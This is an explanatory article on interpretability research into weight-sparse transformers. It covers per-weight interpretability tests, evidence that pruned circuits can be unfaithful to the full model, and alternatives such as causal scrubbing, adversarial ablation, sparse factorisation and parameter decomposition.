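Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from the MLP layers of four models. One is the Python model of Gao and colleagues, in which about 99% of the weights are zero. Two come from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*: a model trained on simple stories with about 98% of its weights at zero, and a dense model with the same architecture. The fourth is Pythia-70m, a small dense language model trained on a broad mix of text.

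A test can fit the text it was written from and fail on other text. The researchers therefore cut each body of text into 12 slices, used the first to write and choose the tests, and scored the chosen tests on the others. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score on ten new slices is at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

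| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse model's rate is only 1.6 times the dense model's on the text used to write the tests, but its robust rate is about six times as high. The gap is larger on the robust rate because more of the dense model's successes were luck. A test that picks positions at random recovers a share of the effect roughly equal to the share of positions it picks, so the cap keeps its expected score at or below 0.5. When a test passed by chance, its score falls back towards that level on new text.

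Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also measured how much of the variation in scores between weights persists across different slices of text. Around 85–90% persisted in the sparse models, but 47% did in Pythia-70m, so about half of the apparent differences between Pythia's weights depended on the choice of text.

The abstract of the workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the column for one new slice, so they come from a weaker test than the one used for the robust rate. The abstract of the July paper gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns, and the paper doesn't explain the range. Both ends lie between a sparse model's robust rate and its rate on one new slice, so they may come from a test that is stricter than the one-slice test but weaker than the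 robust one.

Some of the drop from 35.3% to 15.0% may also come from looking at different weights. The standard errors are 3.9 and 1.7 percentage points. If these are ordinary sampling errors, the first figure is based on about 150 weights and the second on about 440.

By any of these measures, most nonzero weights in the sparse models fail. The paper still concludes that the great majority of the models' parameters have explanations, because it counts every zero as explained. With 98% of the weights at zero, this would be true even if every nonzero weight failed. For every 10,000 possible connections, the sparse story model has about 200 nonzero weights, of which 19 pass the robust test. The dense model has 10,000, of which 150 pass, so it has more passing weights, but they are scattered among far more that fail.

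### A weight for "import" and "from"

One of the clearest examples is the weight from channel 690 to neuron 1203 in the Python model. Its test is true if the current token is `import` or `from`, and has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The test checks only the token, so it can't distinguish the Python keyword from the same letters in a name such as `absolute_import`, which appears in the example text for this weight.

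Removing this weight raises the average loss by 0.00042. That is large for a single weight in these models, where the effects range from above 0.001 to below 0.000001. If `import` and `from` made up 1% of the text and the whole effect fell on them, the loss at each occurrence would rise by an average of 0.042.

The interpretable weights are concentrated among those with large effects. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the robust test. Very few weights in the dense story model have effects that large, and none of the sampled weights in Pythia-70m do.

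A dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so each weight tends to have a smaller effect. Smaller effects are harder to describe, which complicates the comparison with sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also do better in comparisons between weights with effects of similar size. But for the largest effects, the comparison includes few or no dense weights.

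### One neuron, several descriptions

Two connections in the string circuit have clear descriptions outside that task. The weights from channel 207 to neuron 863 and from channel 205 to neuron 2790, the neurons that detect double and single quotation marks, scored 0.99 and 0.98. Other weights into the same neurons scored much lower, such as those from channel 294 to neuron 863 (0.00) and from channel 316 to neuron 2790 (0.34). A neuron with a clear role can therefore have inputs that the method can't explain.

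Another weight in the string circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. When the test could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98. A negative score means restoring the weight at the chosen positions was worse than leaving it out. With access to the eight preceding tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. The same quotation mark can open or close a string, so the token alone isn't enough to tell which.

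In other cases, the weights give more detail than the neuron's activations. Neuron 1863 in the Python model fires mostly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method found a separate description for each, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits.

The sparse story model has a neuron that fires on words like "announced", "whispered" and "said", so most people would probably call it a detector of speech verbs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 input weights with the strongest peak effects:

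| Number of weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|
| 6 | speech verbs, which raise the activation |
| 3 | words like "thought" and "believed", which lower it |
| 1 | "would" and "could", which lower it |
| 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| 3 | narrower cases, such as the word "as" |

This is more informative than the label "speech verbs" because it includes what keeps the neuron from firing on similar words. But not all of these descriptions meet the standard. The one for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, and the role was assigned partly because it fits with the neighbouring weights.

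### Weights with tiny effects

The speech-verb neuron has 66 other nonzero input weights, each with an effect too small to measure reliably. Many small weights can still matter together, as they did in the neuron with 996 small inputs described earlier. Removing all 66 at once would show whether they matter here, but the paper reports only single-weight ablations for this neuron.

In one tiny dense model, a large number of weak connections could be ignored together, up to a point. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained the model, a one-layer transformer, and calculated its virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one token, position or learned feature on another part of the model, computed by multiplying the trained weights along the path between them. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect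 on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, while removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

Turner and colleagues also found that a single virtual weight usually helps the model on some tokens and hurts it on others. If trained weights behave the same way, D is a net figure and the score can mislead. Suppose a weight lowers the loss by 5 units in some places and raises it by 4 in others, so D is 1. A test that finds only 0.8 units of the benefit has a recovery of 0.8 and passes, even though it missed 84% of the 5-unit benefit.

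One of the paper's examples shows this pattern mildly. The weight for the word "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22, so it helps where the test is true and does some harm elsewhere.

Scoring each test on ten new slices should remove many accidental passes, because a small net effect is likely to vary from slice to slice. The problem is probably smallest for weights with large effects, which include most of the interpretable ones. In the tiny dense model, nearly all the virtual weights with the largest effects helped, and the most helpful ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

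### How the choice of describer affects the rates

The main runs used Gemini 3 Flash to write the tests. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and was higher with stronger language models. It also rose with the number of tests per weight, levelling off at about 100 tests in the sparse models.

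The four networks ranked in the same order with every language model, number of tests and passing score tried. The tests for sparse models were not unusually long either. In the two story models, the median lengths were 162 and 164 characters. So there is good evidence that sparse models do better on this measure, but the percentages depend heavily on who or what writes the descriptions.

The choice of text may also have lowered the Python model's rate. The model's training data isn't public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that public Python code usually contains comments, names and strings with words this model never saw in training. This made it hard to interpret the examples that most strongly activated the model's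 units, so Lin, Chanin and Hanna simplified the code first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked that the model predicts CodeParrot better than English stories, with a loss of 2.34 compared with 3.70, but this shows only that CodeParrot is closer to the training data than the stories are.

### Knowing when is not knowing what

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their method finds when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, in the hand-built two-neuron network from earlier, neuron P has an output weight of +1 to the first score and −1 to the second. Removing either weight changes the output exactly when the second number is larger, so the two weights would get identical descriptions, even though one raises the first score and the other lowers the second.

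A description can also pass without picking out one unified concept. Most of the tests check whether the current token is on a list, and one of the paper's examples lists three word fragments, "th", "ode" and "b". A weight that matters on all three can count as interpretable, even though a neuron that responded to three unrelated fragments would count as polysemantic.

On the other hand, the method misses descriptions that a short Python function can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person or whether an earlier bracket is still open. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore consider their rates a lower bound on what the method could find. This is reasonable given the kinds of descriptions they allow, but their generous cap on how broad a test can be inflates the rates.

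## Do the small circuits describe what the network really does?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and left the rest of the model running. The circuit search of Gao and colleagues instead switches off almost every node and keeps the few that can still do the task. Those few nodes then run under conditions that never occur in the full model, so they may compute the right answers in a different way. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it computes its answers the same way the full model does.

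Choosing which nodes to keep is also a kind of training. Jacob Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), cites earlier work in which researchers got good results on vision tasks by applying similar masks to networks with random weights. Because those weights were untrained, the performance came entirely from the choice of mask.

### How a wrong circuit can pass the usual tests

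Suppose a network has to continue a sentence with "she" or "he", depending on a name. Three nodes each add a number to a score, and the network picks "she" if the total is positive. For a female name, A adds 3, B adds −3 and C adds 2. For a male name, all three numbers have the opposite sign. If half the names are female, each node averages zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation have the same effect.

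| Nodes left working | Score for a female name |
|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full network) | 2 |
| A | 3 |
| B and C | −1 |
| C | 2 |

In the full network, A and B always cancel each other out, and C determines the answer. But A alone gets every name right, so it is sufficient for the task. Removing A makes the network get every name wrong, so A is also necessary. A circuit containing only A therefore passes both of the usual tests, even though it leaves out C.

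A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, described the same problem in a comment on Drori's post. If you ablate many nodes in a large network, you can get almost any result with very few nodes left, because you can choose which nodes to remove so that the effects cancel as needed.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation partly by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That may be true when nodes are removed at random. But a search tries many combinations and keeps the best ones, so it can find the cases where unusual activations help.

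### What the replication confirmed

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories, including the sparse story model from the previous section. One was dense and had 128 residual channels. The sparse ones had 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 channels, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. The tasks used ordinary English instead of code:

| Task | Example | Circuits in the sparse models |
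|---|---|---|
| Pronoun for one name | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | smaller than in the dense model |
| Pronoun for the first of two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her" | smaller than in the dense model |
| Question mark or full stop | "why do you want that key?" | smaller in two of the three sparse models, and by less |

These sizes are measured in nodes, whereas the 16-fold difference Gao and colleagues found was in edges. So the replication adds some evidence that sparse models also need fewer nodes, at least on two of these tasks. The comparison is less tightly controlled than the original because the number of nonzero weights varied between models, from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

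The circuits also looked readable. In the circuit for two names, an attention head attends most strongly to the beginning of the prompt and its value channels mark the gender of names, so the first name counts for much more than the second. The head then writes to a node that is positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male, and a positive value makes "him" less likely. This is a sensible way to do the task, but the full model does not use that node this way.

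### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". There is no reason to expect the full model to do this. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the correct word. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

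This is less surprising given how many circuits are possible. If a model has 20,000 nodes, there are about 2³²¹ ways to choose 30 of them, and the chosen nodes only have to tell ten names apart and favour the right word. There are only about 2¹²¹ ways to choose 10 nodes. The circuit for the real task was therefore chosen from far fewer possibilities, which suggests that it reflects something the model learned. But a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough to show that the full model performs the task.

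### Missing attention and changed meanings

The circuit for the first task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so within the circuit the head's attention scores are all equal and it attends equally to every token.

The circuit still works because its value nodes fire strongly on names and hardly at all on other words. In a prompt of seven tokens, a value of 7 on the name and 0 elsewhere averages to 1 wherever the name appears. The circuit can therefore pass on the gender without finding the name, so someone reading it would miss an important part of what the head does. The string circuit of Gao and colleagues doesn't have this particular flaw, since it includes both the query and the key.

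Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1651, layer 0 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| 244, layer 1 | shows the gender of the first of two names | does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| 1455, layer 1 | negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | does not separate questions from statements at the last token |

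Pruning can change what a node means even though the node's weights stay the same, because it removes some of the node's inputs. Suppose a node adds a signal that is 1 on every name to a signal that is −1 on female names and 0 on male names. The node is then 1 on male names and 0 on female names. If pruning removes the first signal, the node becomes 0 on male names and −1 on female names, much like node 1651.

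The first change is fairly mild, because the invented node separates male from female names by the same amount in both versions. The other two are more serious, because each node carries information in the circuit that it does not carry at the last token in the full model, where it is needed to predict the next word. If you name neurons from their activations in a pruned circuit, the names can therefore be wrong for the full model.

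### A circuit that learns the wrong rule

For the task with two names, Drori ran the search only on prompts where one name was male and the other female. Two rules give the right answer on all of them. One uses the pronoun for the first name, and the other uses the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name. They disagree when both names have the same gender:

| First name | Second name | Correct answer | Pronoun for the first name | Opposite of the second name |
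|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The full model with 3,072 channels gives the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". It must therefore rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the 77 resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented only the second rule.

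The prompts are part of the problem, because they did not favor one rule over the other. The full model might also use the second rule a little, which would fit its lower probability on same-gender prompts. In that case, the search isolated a real but minor part of the model, which a reader would still mistake for the main part.

The runs differed only in their random choices, yet some circuits generalised to same-gender prompts and others did not. Someone who runs the search once and studies the resulting circuit cannot tell which kind it is.

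*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar problem with other ways of simplifying a model. A simplified version can closely match the original on the data used to fit it but behave differently on other data. Gao and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to check circuits for faithfulness.

### How LayerNorm amplifies the nodes that remain

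LayerNorm gives a small circuit another advantage. It divides the residual stream by its typical size, which is the square root of the average squared value. Removing most nodes makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the remaining values come out larger.

Here is an invented example with four channels, where the first one favours the right answer. In the full model, five nodes each add 1 to this channel, and other nodes add to the other three. The circuit keeps only one of the five nodes.

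| Version | First channel | Other channels | Divided by | First channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 5, −5 and 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Circuit | 1 | 0, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Circuit, with the full model's divisor | 1 | 0, 0 and 0 | 5 | 0.2 |

The circuit has a fifth of the full model's evidence for the right answer, but its signal after LayerNorm is twice as strong as the full model's because LayerNorm divides it by a smaller number. Drori found that the residual stream just before the final LayerNorm was indeed smaller in pruned models.

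The remedy in the last row, freezing LayerNorm, is to run the full model on a text, save the numbers that LayerNorm divides by, and reuse them when running the circuit on the same text. (Zhang's limit on LayerNorm in pruned vision transformers has a similar purpose.) With freezing, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so they had been small partly because of amplification.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the model with 3,072 channels, circuits found with freezing did better on same-gender prompts than circuits found without it. In the model with 1,024 channels, they did worse, which surprised Drori. The results may depend on the search settings. Drori tuned these once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could have affected them all. Drori still considers freezing the right approach in principle.

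### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Drori replaced removed activations with zero (zero ablation), while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages (mean ablation). Zero ablation gave much smaller circuits at the same loss in nearly all of Drori's comparisons, so Drori used it for everything else. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have had about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task.

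These results show that circuits found with zero ablation can be unfaithful. They don't show how often this happens with mean ablation, though cancelling nodes and LayerNorm can mislead either kind of search. The first commenter on Drori's post calls the evidence on changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp", but reports that their own group generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation than with zero ablation.

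Zero ablation can also mislead when a unit's output is normally far from zero, as in the first section's example. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* finds that the two methods lead to different conclusions about whether one attention head is responsible for a feature. That head had never output exactly zero during training. This matters less for single nodes in Drori's models, where at most a quarter of the residual channels can be nonzero at once, but ablating thousands of nodes together still produces an unusual number of zeros.

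Dense models show the same sensitivity to method. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three known circuits and identified six ways ablation experiments often differ. Measured faithfulness depended heavily on these details, and when tested more precisely, two of the circuits were much less faithful than earlier reports suggested.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2022, called causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues describe it as two conditions:

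- If you claim that two activations of a node mean the same thing, you must be able to swap one for the other without changing performance. For example, if a node is said to be above some value exactly when the current token is a variable that holds a string, then any other normal activation above that value should work equally well.
- If you claim that a node doesn't matter, you must be able to replace its activation with any value it takes on other text.

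Mean ablation tests only a weak form of the second condition, because it tries a single value for each ablated node. If only A matters in the network with nodes A, B and C, you can give B and C their values from other prompts. If you draw the two prompts separately, B and C can both push the score in the opposite direction from A, and the score for a female name drops from 3 to −2. This happens in a quarter of cases.

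Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet either condition. They tested the first by trying to restrict every node to two values, which worked on some tasks but failed on others. In early experiments, the second condition was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation criterion. They think full confidence in their circuits would require some version of causal scrubbing. Drori also sees causal scrubbing as a promising direction, but thinks it may be too strict.

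### Ablating random or adversarial sets of nodes

The researcher who commented on cancelling nodes recommends switching off only some of the nodes outside the circuit. A program can choose these nodes at random, or it can search for the set that makes the circuit perform worst, in which case it is called an adversary. A circuit that works only when certain other nodes are absent will fail, because the adversary can leave those nodes on. The commenter says this also makes it unnecessary to freeze LayerNorm.

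The table compares the tests on three possible circuits in the invented network:

| Circuit | Score with everything else removed | Right answers with values from random prompts | Worst score the adversary can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 75% | 0 |
| C | 2 | 75% | −1 |
| A and C | 5 | 100% | 2 |

The stricter tests correctly reject A alone. They also reject C alone, even though C determines the answer in the full network, because B can outweigh C when A isn't there to cancel B. Only A and C together pass. Circuits that pass such tests can therefore be larger and can include nodes whose effects always cancel in practice.

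An adversary that is too powerful can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in a particular prompt. The commenter's group limits this by making the adversary choose the same nodes for a whole batch of texts.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used random ablations for a different purpose, to train a method that splits a network's weights into parts that are each needed only occasionally. The same group later switched to adversarial ablations in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Neither method was designed to find circuits in weight-sparse transformers, but the same kinds of ablation could be used to test those circuits.

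### Testing circuits on other prompts

A simpler check is to run the circuit and the full model on prompts that the search did not use. Drori discovered the wrong rule this way. But you have to think of prompts on which the possible rules give different outputs, and you may not think of the rule that the circuit actually uses. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addresses this by searching for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's.

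You can also train the circuit to reproduce the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, and compare circuits only when they match their models equally well, as Zhang did. This would exclude the nonsense circuit, because the full model doesn't give those answers. It wouldn't exclude the wrong pronoun rule if every prompt had names of different genders, since both rules would match the model's usual answers.

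As another measure of faithfulness, Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rises when each is removed, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori tested scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most text and had no apparent meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep other activations in their normal range. It isn't clear that a good explanation has to include such nodes, so the low scores are hard to interpret.

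### What this means for sparse training

Drori concludes that the fault lies in how the circuits are extracted, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. A weight-sparse model could be easy to understand even if this extraction method misrepresents it. As a next step, Drori proposes checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the extraction method gives faithful ones, but has not done this.

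Some of the difference in circuit size could come from the search having more nodes to choose from in the sparse models, although nobody has measured how much. Drori's widest sparse model has 32 times as many channels as the dense one, and therefore roughly 32 times as many nodes, which makes it easier to find a small set that happens to work.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand have more support than the search alone provides. They used the bracket circuit to correctly predict two of the full model's mistakes, and they checked a node in the string circuit on all the training data. Both checks test the model itself, though neither proves that a circuit is complete. They did not check every circuit in their averages this way.

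Drori expects attribution graphs, another way of tracing a model's computation, to be more faithful, because the procedure for shrinking them does not directly optimise the model's answers. But they can mislead for other reasons. Some are built with cross-layer transcoders, separate networks trained to stand in for a model's MLP layers using features that are easier to name. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these on a toy logic network whose computation was known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the same outputs but hid the chain.

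## Can any of this be used on large models?

So far, researchers have used these methods on small pieces of large networks, or on whole networks that are small by current standards. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the best-known piece that people understood entirely by hand. Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt them with hand-set weights, compared the new neurons' responses with those of the originals, and also put the new neurons into the network in place of the originals. This is a stronger check than most circuits get, because the later layers had to work with the new neurons' outputs.

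The reconstructed part of the network is small. Only ten of the layer's 480 neurons are curve detectors, and the reconstruction doesn't extend to the later layers that choose among 1,000 classes. Curves are also an easy case. The ten neurons all detect curves, just at different angles, so one explanation covers them all, and their weights form pictures that a person can recognise. Few neurons in a language model have either advantage.

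### Why sparse training is so expensive

Training a sparse model from the start avoids having to untangle a dense one, but Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run.

Modern AI chips are poorly suited to skipping multiplications by zero. They do most of their arithmetic in circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers as large as 128 by 256. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size holds about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,700 zeros. The chip's general-purpose circuits can pick out the nonzero weights one by one, but on Nvidia's H100 chip they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose circuits finish sooner only when fewer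 than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

They argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not close the gap, because the wiring needed to carry any weight to any place would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

Training also takes extra computation and memory. Zeroed weights can return, so the procedure has to calculate an update for every possible weight, and the optimizer stores running averages for all of them. The model is also partly dense for much of its training. That period could be shortened, since Gao and colleagues got a similar final loss when they made the model sparse within the first few training steps. But they do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope instead to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

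Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that more computing power would not remove. Human labour is another limit, since studying a simple circuit by hand took about a day. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models to be extremely large.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

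A sparse model that can't replace a large dense one might still help explain it. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connecting the two with bridges, one before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. The decoder is linear, so each channel of the sparse model corresponds to a fixed pattern across the channels of the dense one.

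Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also uses mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's. Each of the eight blocks in a four-layer model can come from either the sparse or the dense model, which gives 256 combinations, but training covers only those that switch models once.

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in the sparse model and made the corresponding change in the four-layer dense model. In the first test, the text contained a double-quoted string, and the chosen channel recorded the type of quotation mark. As an invented example, suppose the channel is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, so switching from double to single changes it by −2. If the channel's pattern in the dense model is 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5 on three channels, the test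 multiplies that pattern by −2 and adds the results, −0.6, 0.2 and −1, to those channels. As the researchers increased the change from zero to its full size, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

The second test used the fact that Python code needs a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. A second sparse model, connected to the same dense one, had a channel that was strongly negative on lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except`, which all end in a colon. Moving this channel towards its `while True` value made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that they had changed only part of what determines the dense model's prediction.

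These tests show that a pattern found through the sparse model can push the dense model's answer in the expected direction, but not that the dense model computes the quote type through similar connections. You could also get such a pattern without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations on double-quoted text from those on single-quoted text. A comparison with this simpler method would show how much the bridge adds.

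Bridges still require training a sparse model, so covering everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on texts that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusals.

### Making only the last layer sparse

Making only the last layer sparse and leaving the rest of the network dense takes much less computation. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), Wong, Santurkar and Madry kept the features that a trained network computes and fitted a new final layer with few nonzero weights. The score for each class then depends on a short list of features. The networks remained highly accurate, and experiments with people indicated that the sparse layers made them easier to interpret. The short lists also helped reveal misleading cues that the networks relied on.

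Most research on sparse weights relies on automatic scores or the researchers' own judgement, so a test with human participants is valuable. But a sparse last layer explains only the model's final step, because dense layers still compute the few features each output uses.

### Rewriting trained weights as sparse factors

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies sparsity to the rest of a trained network by replacing each weight matrix with two sparse ones. Suppose four outputs each add up the same four inputs, which takes 16 weights of 1. A new unit in the middle can add up the inputs once and pass the total to all four outputs. This takes four connections in and four out, so eight weights replace the original 16.

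Real weight matrices rarely simplify this neatly, so the method fixes the number of nonzero weights and searches for the pair of matrices that best reproduces the original outputs on a sample of text. The new middle units then become the nodes of a circuit.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. Their version came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text, while the trained alternatives, including a transcoder, took about a million. At equal loss, their circuits for four simple language tasks had fewer connections than the transcoder's, and the result also held for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Counting connections favours their method because it limits connections directly, but they report that their circuits generally used fewer units as well.

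Replacing one matrix in a large model is much easier than replacing all of them, because small errors build up from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues did replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Each version has about 27 million nonzero weights in these matrices:

| Version | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
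| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, then further training | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Trained sparse from the start | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

The second version matched the third with less than 1% of the text, but GPT-2 Small had already been trained on a great deal of text before the factorisation began. This saves text for someone who already has a dense model, but it doesn't mean that sparse training wastes 99% of its data.

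The circuits were about equally compact on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely hurt its performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the task. This result is less favorable to sparse training than Gao and colleagues' result, but the models differ in important ways. Yan and colleagues did not limit activations, and they kept about a third as many nonzero weights as the dense matrices had, whereas Gao and colleagues went as low as 1 in 1,000.

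There is only limited evidence that people can understand the new units. Yan and colleagues examined six of the 9,208 units in a version of GPT-2 Small, all of which ranked highly on a task about comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

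### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition allows every connection to stay nonzero. It looks for parts of the weights that the network can do without on any given input. Here is a network with two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights:

| | Weights into the first output | Weights into the second output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Component A | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
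| Component B | 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 |

The two components add up to the original. Inputs of 1 and 1 give outputs of 3 and 3, all from A. Inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 1 and −1, all from B. If the network's inputs are always equal or opposite, only one component contributes at a time, even though the network uses all four weights every time. A's output depends on the sum of the inputs and B's on their difference, which is easier to describe than four separate weights.

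Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed an early version of the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends it to every attention and MLP matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. A second network estimates how necessary each component is at each token, and training pushes these estimates down. Training also uses random and adversarial ablations to keep the model's predictions about the same when any combination of the components that seem unnecessary is partly or completely removed.

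The result has about 10,000 active components, and an average of 205 are needed at each token. Some correspond to attention behaviours that are spread over several heads, such as attending to the previous token. The researchers used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which is good evidence that at least some of their descriptions of the components are right.

The 205 components don't reproduce the whole model. The original has a loss of 2.71, and keeping only the components with any estimated importance raises it to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary can also do severe damage by removing only components that are supposed to be unnecessary. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was about 25. The researchers don't think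 a decomposition needs to withstand every possible adversary, but this leaves open how much robustness is enough.

Components can also have more than one meaning. In some decompositions, a component seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The researchers added a penalty on components that are needed often, which makes training more likely to split them up.

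The method has had trouble with larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three language models and compared it with a transcoder and a method of their own. To score a component, they gave a language model four texts that activate it and one that activates a different component, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing is right 20% of the time:

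| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition with an adversary | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The first method may do worse here partly because its developers designed it around the output of a whole, much smaller model. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with it. When they applied its original version to a single matrix of GPT-2 Small, it never reproduced the model's predictions well enough for them to compare circuits.

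Cao and colleagues' method ties each component to a feature of the model's activations and trains it on the matrix's output. This seems to produce components that are easier to name, but the method does not train them to survive arbitrary ablations, because doing so had mixed or negative effects in tests. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the components are faithful to the model's computation. On Qwen-3-8B, the transcoder did about as well, so most of the improvement there may come from using activation features rather than from how the method divides the weights.

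The largest model that Cao and colleagues split up in full was GPT-2 Small, which they divided into 442,368 components. They used these to study a known circuit that identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Removing one pair of components largely suppressed the attention pattern that the researchers expected the pair to control. They only partly understood other components, including one that responded to any token that follows a name, although the known algorithm uses the token after a particular name.

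### Automating the work

These methods can produce more components than people have time to inspect. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 components in the four-layer model would need about 210 working days. At that rate, the components of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, would take more than 35 years.

Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is held back mainly by a lack of good units to describe. If they are right, sparse circuits or weight components could make automation much more effective, because a language model could work from short lists of connections instead of thousands of tangled ones.

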